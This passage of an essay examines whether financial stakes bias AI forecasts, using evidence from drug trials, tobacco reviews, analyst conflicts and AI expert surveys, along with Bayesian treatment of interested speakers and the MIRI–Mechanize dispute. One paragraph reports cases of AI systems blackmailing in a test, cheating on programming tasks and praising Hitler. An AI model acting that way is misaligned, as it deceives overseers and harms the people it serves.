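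The clearest sign of bias was that trials' conclusions agreed with their own results less often in company-funded trials than in others (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). A better drug wouldn't explain this difference, because each trial's conclusions were compared only with its own results.

The gap in the results themselves is harder to interpret. A company that has spent years on a drug may pay for a large trial only when it expects the drug to succeed, and then its trials would come out well without any bias. It could also compare the drug with a weak competitor, or never publish a disappointing trial. Any of these would produce the same ratio. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality. They had only four papers on harmful side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference.

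Some researchers have looked for a funding effect and not found one. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reports no significant link in 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibre. Of the 40 industry-funded trials, 32 reached a positive conclusion (80%), compared with 7 of the 11 that had other declared funding (64%). The ratio of 1.26 is almost the same as Cochrane's, but 11 trials are too few to rule out chance.

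Surgery provides better counter-evidence. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists eleven earlier studies of surgical trials, of which five found a funding effect and six did not. The only two that had searched for trials systematically found no such effect.

Highly cited clinical trials with industry funding usually favour the sponsor's treatment. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 such trials. The results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding. Without trials free of industry money for comparison, these figures can't show what independent researchers would have found. Doctors may also cite trials more often when the treatment worked, which would raise both percentages.

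### Tobacco and stock analysts

In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on passive smoking. The reviews summarised published literature whose contents companies couldn't choose, as they can choose which drugs to test. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of the reviews, and 94% of those concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other 75.

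Barnes and Bero controlled for each article's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed. An industry tie was the only factor that still predicted the conclusion, and it multiplied the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion by about 88. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 16 to 477, but even the low end is far larger than the effect in drug trials. The study can't show how the gap arose. Tobacco companies may have changed some scientists' minds, sought out scientists who already doubted the danger, or both.

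Share prices allow a stricter test because they eventually show whose advice was good. Roni Michaely and Kent Womack (1999) studied companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. Some analysts who recommended a company's shares worked for the bank that had just sold those shares to the public. The shares they recommended did worse than those recommended by analysts at other banks, even though their own bank had examined the company closely and they should have given the best advice. These banks' analysts did better when they recommended companies that their own bank had not taken public, so incompetence alone does not explain the difference.

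Analysts may give bad advice because they sincerely overrate a client or because they are misleading their readers. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar (2014) distinguished these explanations by comparing analysts' recommendations with their profit forecasts. Small investors tend to follow the recommendations, while professionals pay more attention to the forecasts. Analysts who sincerely overrate a client should be too optimistic in both. But many analysts with a conflict of interest published glowing recommendations alongside relatively cautious profit forecasts, which suggests they knew the recommendations were too favorable.

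A similar test might work on AI executives, by comparing their public predictions with the contracts they sign for computers. An executive who tells reporters that AGI is two years away but plans spending as if it were ten years away would show the same kind of inconsistency.

### AI forecasts by employer

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel includes computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI industry staff. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) compared each pair of these groups on every question where one answer clearly implied faster AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The institute concluded that industry staff were not systematically more optimistic than the other groups.

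This is the best evidence against a simple link between employer and forecast, but only 20 of the industry group's 76 members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The other 56 could have hidden a difference among those 20.

A second survey has a similar problem. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at companies that build or apply advanced AI, and 25 AI policy researchers between October 2025 and February 2026. It also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. Open Philanthropy funded the work.

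Respondents had to divide their probability among slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid case, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. Economists gave it a 14% chance on average, superforecasters 12.6% and the public 18%. Respondents then forecast economic growth, both overall and on the assumption that rapid progress happens. These were the median forecasts of annual growth in the United States, averaged over the five years before each date:

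| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2050, if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy staff | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

People who work on AI expected bigger economic effects than economists did, but only in the long run and mostly if progress is rapid. They were also more pessimistic about some of those effects. In the rapid-progress scenario, they expected 8% unemployment in 2050, while economists expected 6%.

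Karger and colleagues conclude that the differences between groups are small compared with the disagreement within each group. The middle half of the AI staff put the chance of slow progress anywhere from 16.5% to 60%. But when answers vary this much, small samples can miss large differences. I calculate roughly that comparing 27 industry staff with 69 economists would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in their average answers only if it were at least about 20 percentage points. The researchers also combined industry and policy staff in most of their analysis, which makes any effect of owning company shares even harder to detect.

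The participants may not be typical either. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished the survey. Company engineers who are willing to spend eight hours on an economist's questionnaire may think more like economists than their fellow engineers do.

Company leaders, who have the most at stake, often make much bolder forecasts than these panels. In January 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. That August Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, predicted that AGI would take another five to ten years. Both men would gain from excitement about AI, so the difference between their forecasts must have other causes. Reporters also quote leaders' most striking predictions, whereas a panel reports its median.

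### Anthropic's staff and the public

The gap between Anthropic's staff and the public is far larger than any of these. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked both groups when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, ranging from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public.

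About a quarter of both Anthropic staff and the public thought AI could already design, run and publish a scientific study, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news report. But nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never manage it, while no more than 2% of staff did.

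Some of the 52-point gap comes from how the surveys worked, but neither that nor shifting public opinion comes close to explaining all of it. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, the public could answer "don't know" and the staff could not, though staff could skip questions. Between 12% and 21% of the public chose that answer, depending on the question, and the researchers left them out of the results. Counting them would have lowered the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. The public sample also came from a volunteer online panel. Public opinion may not be very settled, since the figure rose to 44% when Morning Consult repeated the question in September.

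The rest could come from inside knowledge, from who applies to work at Anthropic, from staff picking up one another's assumptions, or from the shares they own.

TecnoAndroid doubts that privileged access is enough to explain staff forecasts, because it should also give staff a higher opinion of today's AI, and on complex tasks they mostly don't have one. This is a good point, but inside knowledge could affect forecasts more than opinions of current AI. Someone who has watched an unfinished model improve for three months has learned much more about the next version than about the one on sale.

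Experience with AI seems to matter. On average, American workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their own work by 2030. The average was 40% for workers in computing, engineering and science who regularly use AI, and 75% for Anthropic staff. Comparing staff with these more similar workers therefore narrows the gap from 47 points to 35, or by about a quarter. This may understate the effect of experience, because regular use at an ordinary company is not much like working at Anthropic, where 59% of staff said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. The comparison may also overstate the effect, since people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to use it.

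The surveys offer some evidence against a crude financial explanation. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. Staff who wanted to flatter their employer could have predicted that AI would do most of their work and put hardly anyone out of a job. They didn't predict this, but owning shares could still have made them too optimistic about what AI will be able to do.

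Sacher and colleagues also entered each person's answers into an economic model that Anthropic had built. The staff's answers implied median US economic growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the public's implied 5.4%. Karger and colleagues had asked the public directly about growth a few months earlier and got 2.4%. The two samples differ, but the model seems to turn fairly ordinary expectations into growth that the United States has rarely seen. The 17.1% therefore reflects the model's assumptions as well as the staff's beliefs.

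### Who has been right

AI Digest, which publishes a monthly newsletter, asked 421 people to predict AI's progress in 2025, and the AI Futures Project helped to analyse the results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the participants as mostly junior, with 73% claiming some experience in AI. Half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 did well on some questions and badly on others:

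| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 72% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
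| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These participants were among the most enthusiastic forecasters of AI progress, but they still underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an out-of-date starting figure. Many also assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, while Epoch AI calculates that it grew about 4.8-fold.

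Participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the rest but were no more accurate overall. Those who expected them later did very slightly better, though the difference could easily be luck. Cotra, whose 2020 report put transformative AI around 2050, came third out of the 421 participants.

One of the larger forecasting errors came partly from a reasonable theory about companies' incentives. Many participants expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, since a model that is good at breaking into computers attracts unwelcome attention. They therefore lowered their forecasts, and the actual result was 20 points above the median forecast.

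In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and subject specialists to predict how AI would perform by 2025. On four questions about difficult tests, two of them in mathematics, specialists gave the actual results an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters gave them about 10%. Both groups underestimated progress on these tests, but the specialists were less wrong. Across all the tournament's questions that had been settled by 2025, the two groups were about equally accurate.

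Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI would be able to complete with an 80% success rate by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was already close to all three groups' forecasts for the end of the year. Those forecasts differed by half an hour at most.

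Experts on the panel disagreed widely about how likely AI was to substantially help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of very hard mathematics questions, by 2040. In 2025 the median expert gave this a 60% chance, while a quarter of the experts said 30% or less and another quarter said 81% or more.

A simple way to score such a forecast is to square its distance from the truth, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. For an event that happens, a forecast of probability *p* scores

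(1 − *p*)².

The 60% forecast would then score 0.16, an 81% forecast about 0.04 and a 30% forecast 0.49. Forecasters who expected a solution long before the deadline get no extra credit under this method.

The results so far don't show that insiders can be trusted on everything. One burst of progress decided most of the questions, so someone who always predicts rapid progress would score well on them but would have done badly in a slow decade. The scores also compare specialists with superforecasters, or early timelines with late ones, rather than people who own shares in AI companies with people who don't.

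### From test scores to the economy and catastrophe

Test problems are tidier than real work. Epoch AI cites RE-Bench, which tests models on machine learning research. Its tasks have clear goals and quick feedback, while a real research project may involve millions of lines of code and several tasks at once. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same RE-Bench scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will automate research. This is roughly the case for Erdil and Eli Lifland, who helped write *AI 2027*.

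Karger and colleagues asked economists for growth forecasts under each speed of AI progress, and found that most of their disagreement about the long run came from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. This contradicts Cunningham, the economist who left OpenAI for METR, who argued in 2025 that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On his view, forecasters who knew how good AI would become would mostly agree about growth.

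An example shows how this can happen. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2.5% growth otherwise. One thinks rapid progress would raise growth to 3.5% and the other thinks 12%. Their overall forecasts are

0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 3.5% = 2.7%

and

0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 12% = 4.4%.

If they instead agree on 3.5% but one puts the chance of rapid progress at 10% and the other at 50%, their forecasts are 2.6% and 3.0%, a much smaller gap. If real disagreements are like the first case, a good record on benchmarks is weak evidence of who will be right about the economy. An AI researcher may also have no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals or law firms change how they work.

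Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to judge, because nobody can build up a record of predicting human extinction. Three-quarters of the 421 participants gave more than a 10% chance that human-level machines would lead to something extremely bad. Their good forecast for FrontierMath is some evidence that they understand how quickly AI is improving. But a disaster would also depend on what the machines try to do, how well people control them and how governments respond, and no benchmark in the survey measured any of those.

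Forecasters can practise on smaller warning signs, but AI companies control some of these too. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its own rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The median participant gave this a 30% chance, and OpenAI did raise the rating. The survey also asked about the risk that models could manipulate people's opinions, but OpenAI removed that category from its framework during the year, so nobody could score the answers.

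### Separating interest from knowledge

Credit ratings offer a model for a better study. Rating agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and their analysts sometimes leave to work for a company they have rated. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies at the same time. Before leaving, the analysts inflated their ratings of their future employers but not of other companies. Greater optimism or better information about business in general would probably have affected their ratings of other companies too.

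A study of AI staff could follow the same people before and after their financial stake changes, and compare them with colleagues whose stake stays the same. Suppose the first group raises its estimate of some AI milestone from 60% to 70% after receiving new shares, while the others go from 60% to 66%. The estimated effect of the shares is

(70 − 60) − (66 − 60) = 4 percentage points.

Subtracting the colleagues' change removes the effect of any news that everyone in the company heard.

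People often sell shares when they already have doubts, so companies could draw lots to decide which staff may sell in March and which must wait until June. In April, the two groups would have the same access to models, the same colleagues and, on average, the same beliefs when they joined. If those allowed to sell did so, the main difference between the groups would be their shareholdings.

The researchers should include questions about rival companies and questions that will be settled within a year. If shares make staff more optimistic only about their own employer, financial interest is the likely cause. If the people who still own shares are also more accurate, they may be paying closer attention because they have money at risk.

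Such a study would need about 250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point effect, if people's estimates typically shift by about 20 points between surveys for unrelated reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel started with only 20 members from the five leading companies, but Anthropic got 1,334 replies from its own staff in four days.

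## What an incentive argument can and cannot prove

Nobody has yet run a study that separates what AI staff know from what they stand to gain. Critics who doubt a claim because of who made it therefore usually have only the incentive to go on. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. This person gains if other people believe the claim.
2. People who gain from a claim tend to err in its favour.
3. So listeners should discount the claim.

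An incentive argument can be wrong about what somebody gains or about how much the gain influences their conclusions. AI companies can profit from alarm as well as from reassurance, so it is often unclear which conclusion benefits somebody. The influence of funding also varies, and was much weaker in drug trials than in reviews of passive smoking.

Even when both assumptions hold, "discount" can mean two things. Suppose the head of an AI company says that AGI is three years away. A listener might treat this as weaker evidence than the same remark from someone with nothing to sell, which is reasonable. Or the listener might become more doubtful that AGI is that close than before the executive spoke, which makes sense only if executives are more likely to say such things when the claims are false than when they are true. Some people go further and conclude that AGI must be far off because the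 person who called it close sells AI. This is the genetic fallacy: treating a belief's origin as if it settled whether the belief is true.

People also commit this fallacy when they accept a warning because the person who gave it owns no shares. If a critic commits the fallacy, the claim they attack may still be wrong for other reasons.

In a 1941 magazine essay, C. S. Lewis made fun of the habit of assuming that opponents are wrong and explaining how they became so silly. He read a longer version to the Socratic Club at Oxford in 1944. He called the habit "Bulverism" after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies that his father says so only because he is a man. Bulver realises that he can answer any opponent this way and need never refute anybody.

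In a passage quoted under *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), Lewis says that a Bulverist tries to show that "the other man has causes and not reasons". His example is a man who believes he has a lot of money in the bank. To find out whether this is wishful thinking, someone has to check the man's arithmetic. His wishes matter only if the arithmetic is wrong, in which case they may help to explain the mistake.

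This is good advice for anyone who can see the accounts. But if the man asks for a loan and refuses to show them, the lender would be foolish to ignore how much he wants the money. People who hear forecasts about unreleased AI models are often in the lender's position.

### How much to discount an interested speaker

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive soon, which is odds of 3 to 7. An AI executive then says "soon". The listener believes that the executive would say this with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the new odds are

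(3 / 7) × 1.5 = 4.5 / 7,

or a probability of 39%. The executive is heavily biased, but the listener should still move a little in the executive's direction.

A different executive might say "soon" with probability 0.9 whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the listener learns nothing from the remark and stays at 30%, with no reason to go lower.

If the first executive says "not soon", the listener should give that much more weight. The executive would say it with probability 0.1 if AGI were coming soon and 0.4 if it weren't, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4 and the listener's belief that AGI is coming soon falls to about 10%.

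It helps to compare these executives with a neutral expert, and with a speaker who is more likely to say "soon" when it is false:

| Speaker | Chance of saying "soon" if true | Chance of saying "soon" if false | Belief after "soon" | Belief after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 0.8 | 0.2 | 63% | 10% |
| Biased executive | 0.9 | 0.6 | 39% | 10% |
| Executive who ignores the truth | 0.9 | 0.9 | 30% | 30% |
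| Speaker who says "soon" more when it is false | 0.6 | 0.9 | 22% | 63% |

With these numbers, the executive's bias makes "soon" much weaker evidence but leaves "not soon" as strong as it would be from the neutral expert. This is why statements against interest are valuable, but the listener has to identify the interest correctly. For example, a company that sells tools for fixing AI's weaknesses may gain by saying that AGI is some way off.

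The last row is the only one in which hearing "soon" should make the listener more doubtful. Such speakers could exist. For example, a company whose research has stalled might talk up AGI to attract investors, while one that was close might keep quiet to avoid alerting its rivals. But a critic who wants to use someone's forecast as evidence against itself has to argue that the forecaster behaves in a similar way, and pointing out that the person owns shares isn't enough to show this.

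Listeners rarely know whether money has affected a particular speaker. Suppose this listener thinks the speaker is equally likely to be the neutral expert or the executive who ignores the truth. The chance of hearing "soon" is then 0.85 if the claim is true and 0.55 if it is false, so the listener's belief rises to about 40%, compared with 63% if the speaker were certainly neutral. A serious suspicion of bias can therefore justify giving a claim much less weight, even without proof that the speaker is biased.

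Hearing "soon" should also make this listener more suspicious of the speaker. Someone who started out 30% confident that AGI was coming soon should now think it 70% likely that the speaker ignores the truth, compared with 57% for someone who started at 80%. Two careful people can hear the same forecast and disagree about the forecaster's honesty because they already disagreed about AGI. This may partly explain why each side in arguments about AI finds the other side's motives so obvious.

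### The Mechanize founders and MIRI

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that AI systems built with anything like today's training methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once they are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

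That November, the three founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, published a reply titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They objected that the book relied on parables instead of evidence and that its theory could explain anything an AI did. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendly behaviour reveals little about its real motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett et al. answered that the same reasoning would let you suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of planning to poison the office.

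Somebody reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of the discussion was about money. One reader called the founders' arguments reasonable but found it hard to read them in good faith, because the founders' business depends on speeding up AI. The reader would have taken the same arguments more seriously from researchers or philosophers without such a business.

A defender of the essay replied that this logic applies to both sides. According to the defender, MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and both would probably lose their jobs if they announced that the risk of extinction was very low. The defender later explained that this was not meant as an accusation. The aim was to show how easily people make such charges against those they disagree with, without noticing that the charges also fit their own side.

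Others said the two cases were not comparable. A former MIRI intern, who had earned nearly as much as Soares, pointed out that a safety researcher at OpenAI could start on $310,000 to $460,000, plus perhaps $500,000 in equity. If Mechanize succeeds, by contrast, its founders could become billionaires. Another reader answered that all these salaries are very high compared with almost any other research job or charity, so people on both sides have a financial reason to believe that AI matters enormously.

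Comparing salaries doesn't settle much, because a person's financial incentive depends on how much they would lose by changing their mind. On a salary of $600,000, Yudkowsky would lose $100,000 a year by giving up his view if he could earn $500,000 doing something else, but $500,000 a year if he could earn only $100,000. People in the discussion disagreed widely about what he could earn elsewhere. The defender thought Yudkowsky's experience was hardly transferable. One of the Mechanize founders guessed that Yudkowsky could easily find $600,000 elsewhere, and another commenter thought AI companies would pay him well over $1 million.

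A founder's possible loss is much larger. Even a 2% chance of shares worth $1 billion has an expected value of $20 million. The founder who joined the discussion agreed that suspicion of Mechanize was more plausible than suspicion of Yudkowsky, because Mechanize's founders stood to profit far more. But the founder denied that money had shaped these views, and pointed to hundreds of sceptical comments and posts about AI risk starting in 2023, when the founder had no plans to start a company. The founder also argued that writing essays was a poor way to get rich compared with building the business.

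The dated comments are better evidence of where the founder's opinion came from than of why the founder still holds it. Someone who came to believe that Mechanize was helping to destroy the world would have to consider leaving and losing the shares, whether or not they ever wrote an essay. The founder's point about the low value of essays doesn't address this, because it concerns the profit from persuading other people. One reader similarly objected that motivated reasoning is largely self-deception, and that people will give up a lot to keep a consistent story about who they are.

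Yudkowsky also answered for himself, saying he had once received a gift of cryptocurrency, separate from his MIRI pay, which he understood was partly meant to make him feel freer to speak or change his mind. He had already changed MIRI's direction sharply twice. In 2001 he told its main financial supporter, who was paying for an attempt to build powerful AI as fast as possible, that making such AI safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced that technical safety research would not be finished in time, and MIRI shifted mostly to warning the public. He inferred that a third change would not put him out of work.

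His willingness to contradict a funder in 2001 is a good sign, because it went against his own interest. However, both changes made him more worried about AI, and MIRI's current donors presumably share that worry. They might find it harder to accept if he became less worried, though one commenter thought donors would keep giving if he turned to a less drastic problem in AI safety.

Both sides have incentives, as the defender said, but the incentives don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose a listener thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 30%, and that MIRI would warn of one with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it weren't. If the Mechanize founders were equally biased in the other direction, hearing MIRI warn of a catastrophe and the founders deny the danger would leave the listener at 30%. If the chance of MIRI warning when there was no danger were 0.5 instead of 0.8,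 the listener should end up at about 41%. So it is reasonable to ask which side's incentive is stronger, and the founders' probably is. But both sides also gave arguments, and the listener can learn far more from those than from guesses about these probabilities.

The discussion was also a poor place to work out the probabilities. One commenter claimed that an endorsement from Yudkowsky and Soares would be worth billions of dollars to an AI company. Another called this close to nonsense, and a third offered to bet $10,000 against a version of it, but the commenters couldn't agree on how to settle the bet. The defender complained that only one comment addressed the essay's substance, and a moderator later suggested that people spend more time on the arguments themselves.

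### Explanations that fit any conclusion

The founders accused Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could count against, but the founders' own critics risked doing the same. A critic could have dismissed a warning that AI was terrifyingly powerful as advertising, or silence as a way to avoid awkward questions. One founder argued that a person led by money could have kept quiet or started a company with a safety-minded brand, but somebody would surely have found a financial motive for those choices too.

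An explanation that fits every outcome equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, which was Alexander's objection to Taylor's essay on timelines. Such an explanation might still be true, and money may have biased the Mechanize founders. But if the critic would have said they were biased whatever they wrote, the content of their essay is not evidence of bias.

The objection applies only to accusations that make no testable prediction. We can test whether people with a stake reach the convenient conclusion more often than similar people without one. In reviews of passive smoking, they did. But this is a claim about groups, so it gives only a rough idea of how suspicious to be of any one person.

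Testing an accusation against one person is harder but possible. A critic of Mechanize could ask the founders which findings would lead them to stop selling a product. MIRI's critics could ask Yudkowsky and Soares which results would make them halve their estimate of the danger. If such findings appear, the suspicion of bias becomes much weaker if people do what they said they would, and stronger if nothing changes. Writing the answers down beforehand also prevents critics from inventing a new motive afterwards.

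Yudkowsky and Soares may find this harder than the founders would. As one commenter pointed out, some dangers might not appear until AI is far more capable, so the good behavior of today's models may provide little evidence about them. A theory can legitimately make few early predictions for that reason, but outsiders then have fewer chances to find out whether its supporters are reasoning well.

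### When motives stop mattering

Barnett and his co-founders argue that evolution is a bad guide to how AI will turn out. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing that the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the standard way of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They conclude that developers can shape an AI's motives much more precisely than evolution could shape ours.

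A commenter replied that developers don't choose those connections one by one. They choose a fairly simple measure of error and a standard rule for reducing it, and both would easily fit in a genome. This is a good objection, because developers can be able to change every connection without knowing which changes will produce a particular motive. Readers can judge both points without knowing what anyone earns.

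When readers can check every step of an argument, the author's word adds nothing, and so the author's motives don't matter either. In practice, people miss mistakes. Suppose half the arguments on some topic are sound when they come from neutral writers, but only 30% are when they come from writers with a stake. A reader checks one of each and finds no error:

| Share of bad arguments the reader would catch | Chance the neutral writer's argument is sound | Chance the interested writer's argument is sound |
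|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 83% | 68% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% |

A writer's financial motive matters very little to a reader who would catch almost any mistake in the argument. A reader who knows nothing about how AI systems learn would miss more mistakes, and so has good reason to care who wrote it. Motives are also a sensible guide to what to check first, since nobody has time to check everything. A reader with time to check only one paper might reasonably choose the one whose author would make the most money from being believed.

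Careful checking can still miss what an author left out. The online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six kinds of bad behaviour by AI systems, including blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks, and praise for Hitler. The founders reply that such behaviour is rare and more human than alien, and that the millions of people who use AI every day hardly ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. A reader could confirm all of this and still not know how often AI misbehaves when nobody is watching, because the six cases were never meant to be a random sample and a lack of complaints from users is no substitute for a careful search. True facts can mislead when they are shared selectively, so an author's motives remain relevant to the question of what is missing.

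Authors also choose which opponent to answer. One commenter complained that the founders had attacked the book's version of the argument instead of the strongest one available. The commenter argued that AI might be dangerous without being alien, since a person who suddenly became superintelligent might also be dangerous. The founders chose the book because they thought it came closest to a standard statement of the case, which is a fair reason. But a reader who checked their essay and found no errors would still have learned little about the arguments it didn't discuss.

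### Beliefs with accidental causes

An argument that discredits a belief by pointing to the incentives of the people who hold it is one kind of what philosophers call a debunking argument. Egeland defines a debunking argument as an attempt to undermine a belief's rational standing by giving an unflattering account of how people came to hold it. Such accounts can also cite other causes, as when Freud argued that belief in God comes from wishful thinking.

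The philosopher G. A. Cohen applied the idea to himself in the lecture *Paradoxes of Conviction*. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate study because leaving Montreal for Europe sounded more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. Oxford philosophers cared a great deal about the difference between analytic and synthetic truths. Analytic truths, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", are true because of what the words mean, while synthetic truths also depend on what the world is like. Harvard's leading philosopher, Willard Van Orman Quine, had argued that there was no such division.

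Cohen studied Quine's arguments against the analytic/synthetic distinction closely and decided they were bad. But he noticed that most people of his generation who had studied at Harvard agreed with Quine, and he couldn't believe this was a coincidence. He had to admit that, in some sense, he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which is not a reason to think the distinction is sound.

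He turned this worry into an argument:

1. It isn't rational to believe one thing over a rival if you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer it if you can't justifiably think that your grounds are better than the other side's.
3. Many people can see that their upbringing, and not better grounds, explains why they hold their view instead of the rival one.
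4. So those beliefs are irrational.

Cohen found the conclusion hard to accept and was not sure that the argument was sound. But the argument doesn't commit the genetic fallacy. Boot, in a commentary also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, points out that Cohen questions whether such beliefs are rational, not whether they are true. Whether there is a distinction between analytic and synthetic truths doesn't depend on where Cohen studied.

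The argument also does not apply to people who have better grounds for their belief. Someone raised to believe that the Earth is round would probably have believed it was flat if raised among flat-earthers, but this needn't worry them, because they can point to overwhelming evidence. Cohen was less impressed by people who say they have heard a deeper case for their own side. He had heard a very sophisticated defence of the distinction at Oxford, but students at Harvard had presumably heard an equally sophisticated attack on it.

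In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) imagines believing that a friend's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory explains why he holds the belief and also gives him a good reason to hold it. So finding the cause of a belief is not enough to undermine it. The critic must also show that the cause is not a good reason to hold the belief.

Accusations of bias about AI often don't specify what caused the belief or whether that cause is a good reason to hold it. "You only think AGI is close because you work at an AI company" could mean that the person has watched unreleased models do difficult research, which is a reason to think AGI is close. It could also mean that they want their shares to go up, which is not a reason to think so. Or it could mean that their colleagues all say AGI is close, which is a reason only if those colleagues would have said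 something else had the research been going badly.

Suppose two equally able friends finish their doctorates. One joins an AI company in San Francisco because their partner has found a job there, and the other joins an economics department in Toronto. Five years later, the first puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 80% and the second puts it at 20%. Each realises they would probably hold the other's view if they had moved to the other city.

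The company researcher and the economist have each learned that their own confidence is weaker evidence than it felt, but not that their forecast is wrong. Swapping views would make no sense, because the other person's view also came from their surroundings. The natural next step is to compare evidence. The researcher may have test results that the economist has never seen, while the economist may know how long factories took to adopt electric motors. If they still disagree once each understands the other's evidence, both will find it hard to justify staying at 80% or 20%, and both should move towards the middle.

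Cohen's argument is probably less threatening to the researcher and the economist than it was to Cohen himself. The two groups of philosophers had much the same evidence, because Quine's paper was available at Oxford, but people inside and outside an AI company often have different evidence. If a confidentiality agreement stops the researcher from sharing the test results, the researcher can reasonably stay more confident than the economist. The economist can't check the results and still has to judge how much to trust a possibly biased speaker.

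The political philosopher Brian Barry objected to Cohen that two people can disagree about a play, admit that their reasons are inconclusive, and both be rational. Cohen replied that this is fine while each thinks they are the better judge, but peculiar once both agree that only their backgrounds explain the disagreement. Forecasters, unlike theatregoers, can test who judges better by making short-term predictions. If the company researcher has beaten the economist on ten questions about the past year, the researcher has a reason for some extra confidence that doesn't depend on living in San Francisco.

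In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks how often people can rationally protect a belief by deciding that those who disagree with it are biased. A researcher who dismisses an economist's view this way needs a reason to think that the economist is the more biased of the two. Feeling objective is not such a reason, because Babcock and colleagues' participants felt objective too.

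## Disclosure, divestment and independent evaluation

People judge their own bias badly, so most safeguards change a person's situation instead of asking them to be more careful. Each one leaves some routes open:

| Safeguard | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Nothing directly, but readers can discount what they read | The author's own bias |
| Ban on equity | A personal stake in the share price | Salary, friendships and hopes of a job |
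| Refusing company money | A company's power to reward or punish through fees | The need for access, and donors' preferences |
| Pooled or public funding | A company's choice of who studies it | The preferences of whoever runs the pool |
| Guaranteed right to publish | Control over publication | Evidence the company never shows |
| Scored forecasts | Careless use of companies' assumptions | Predictions that nobody can score for decades |
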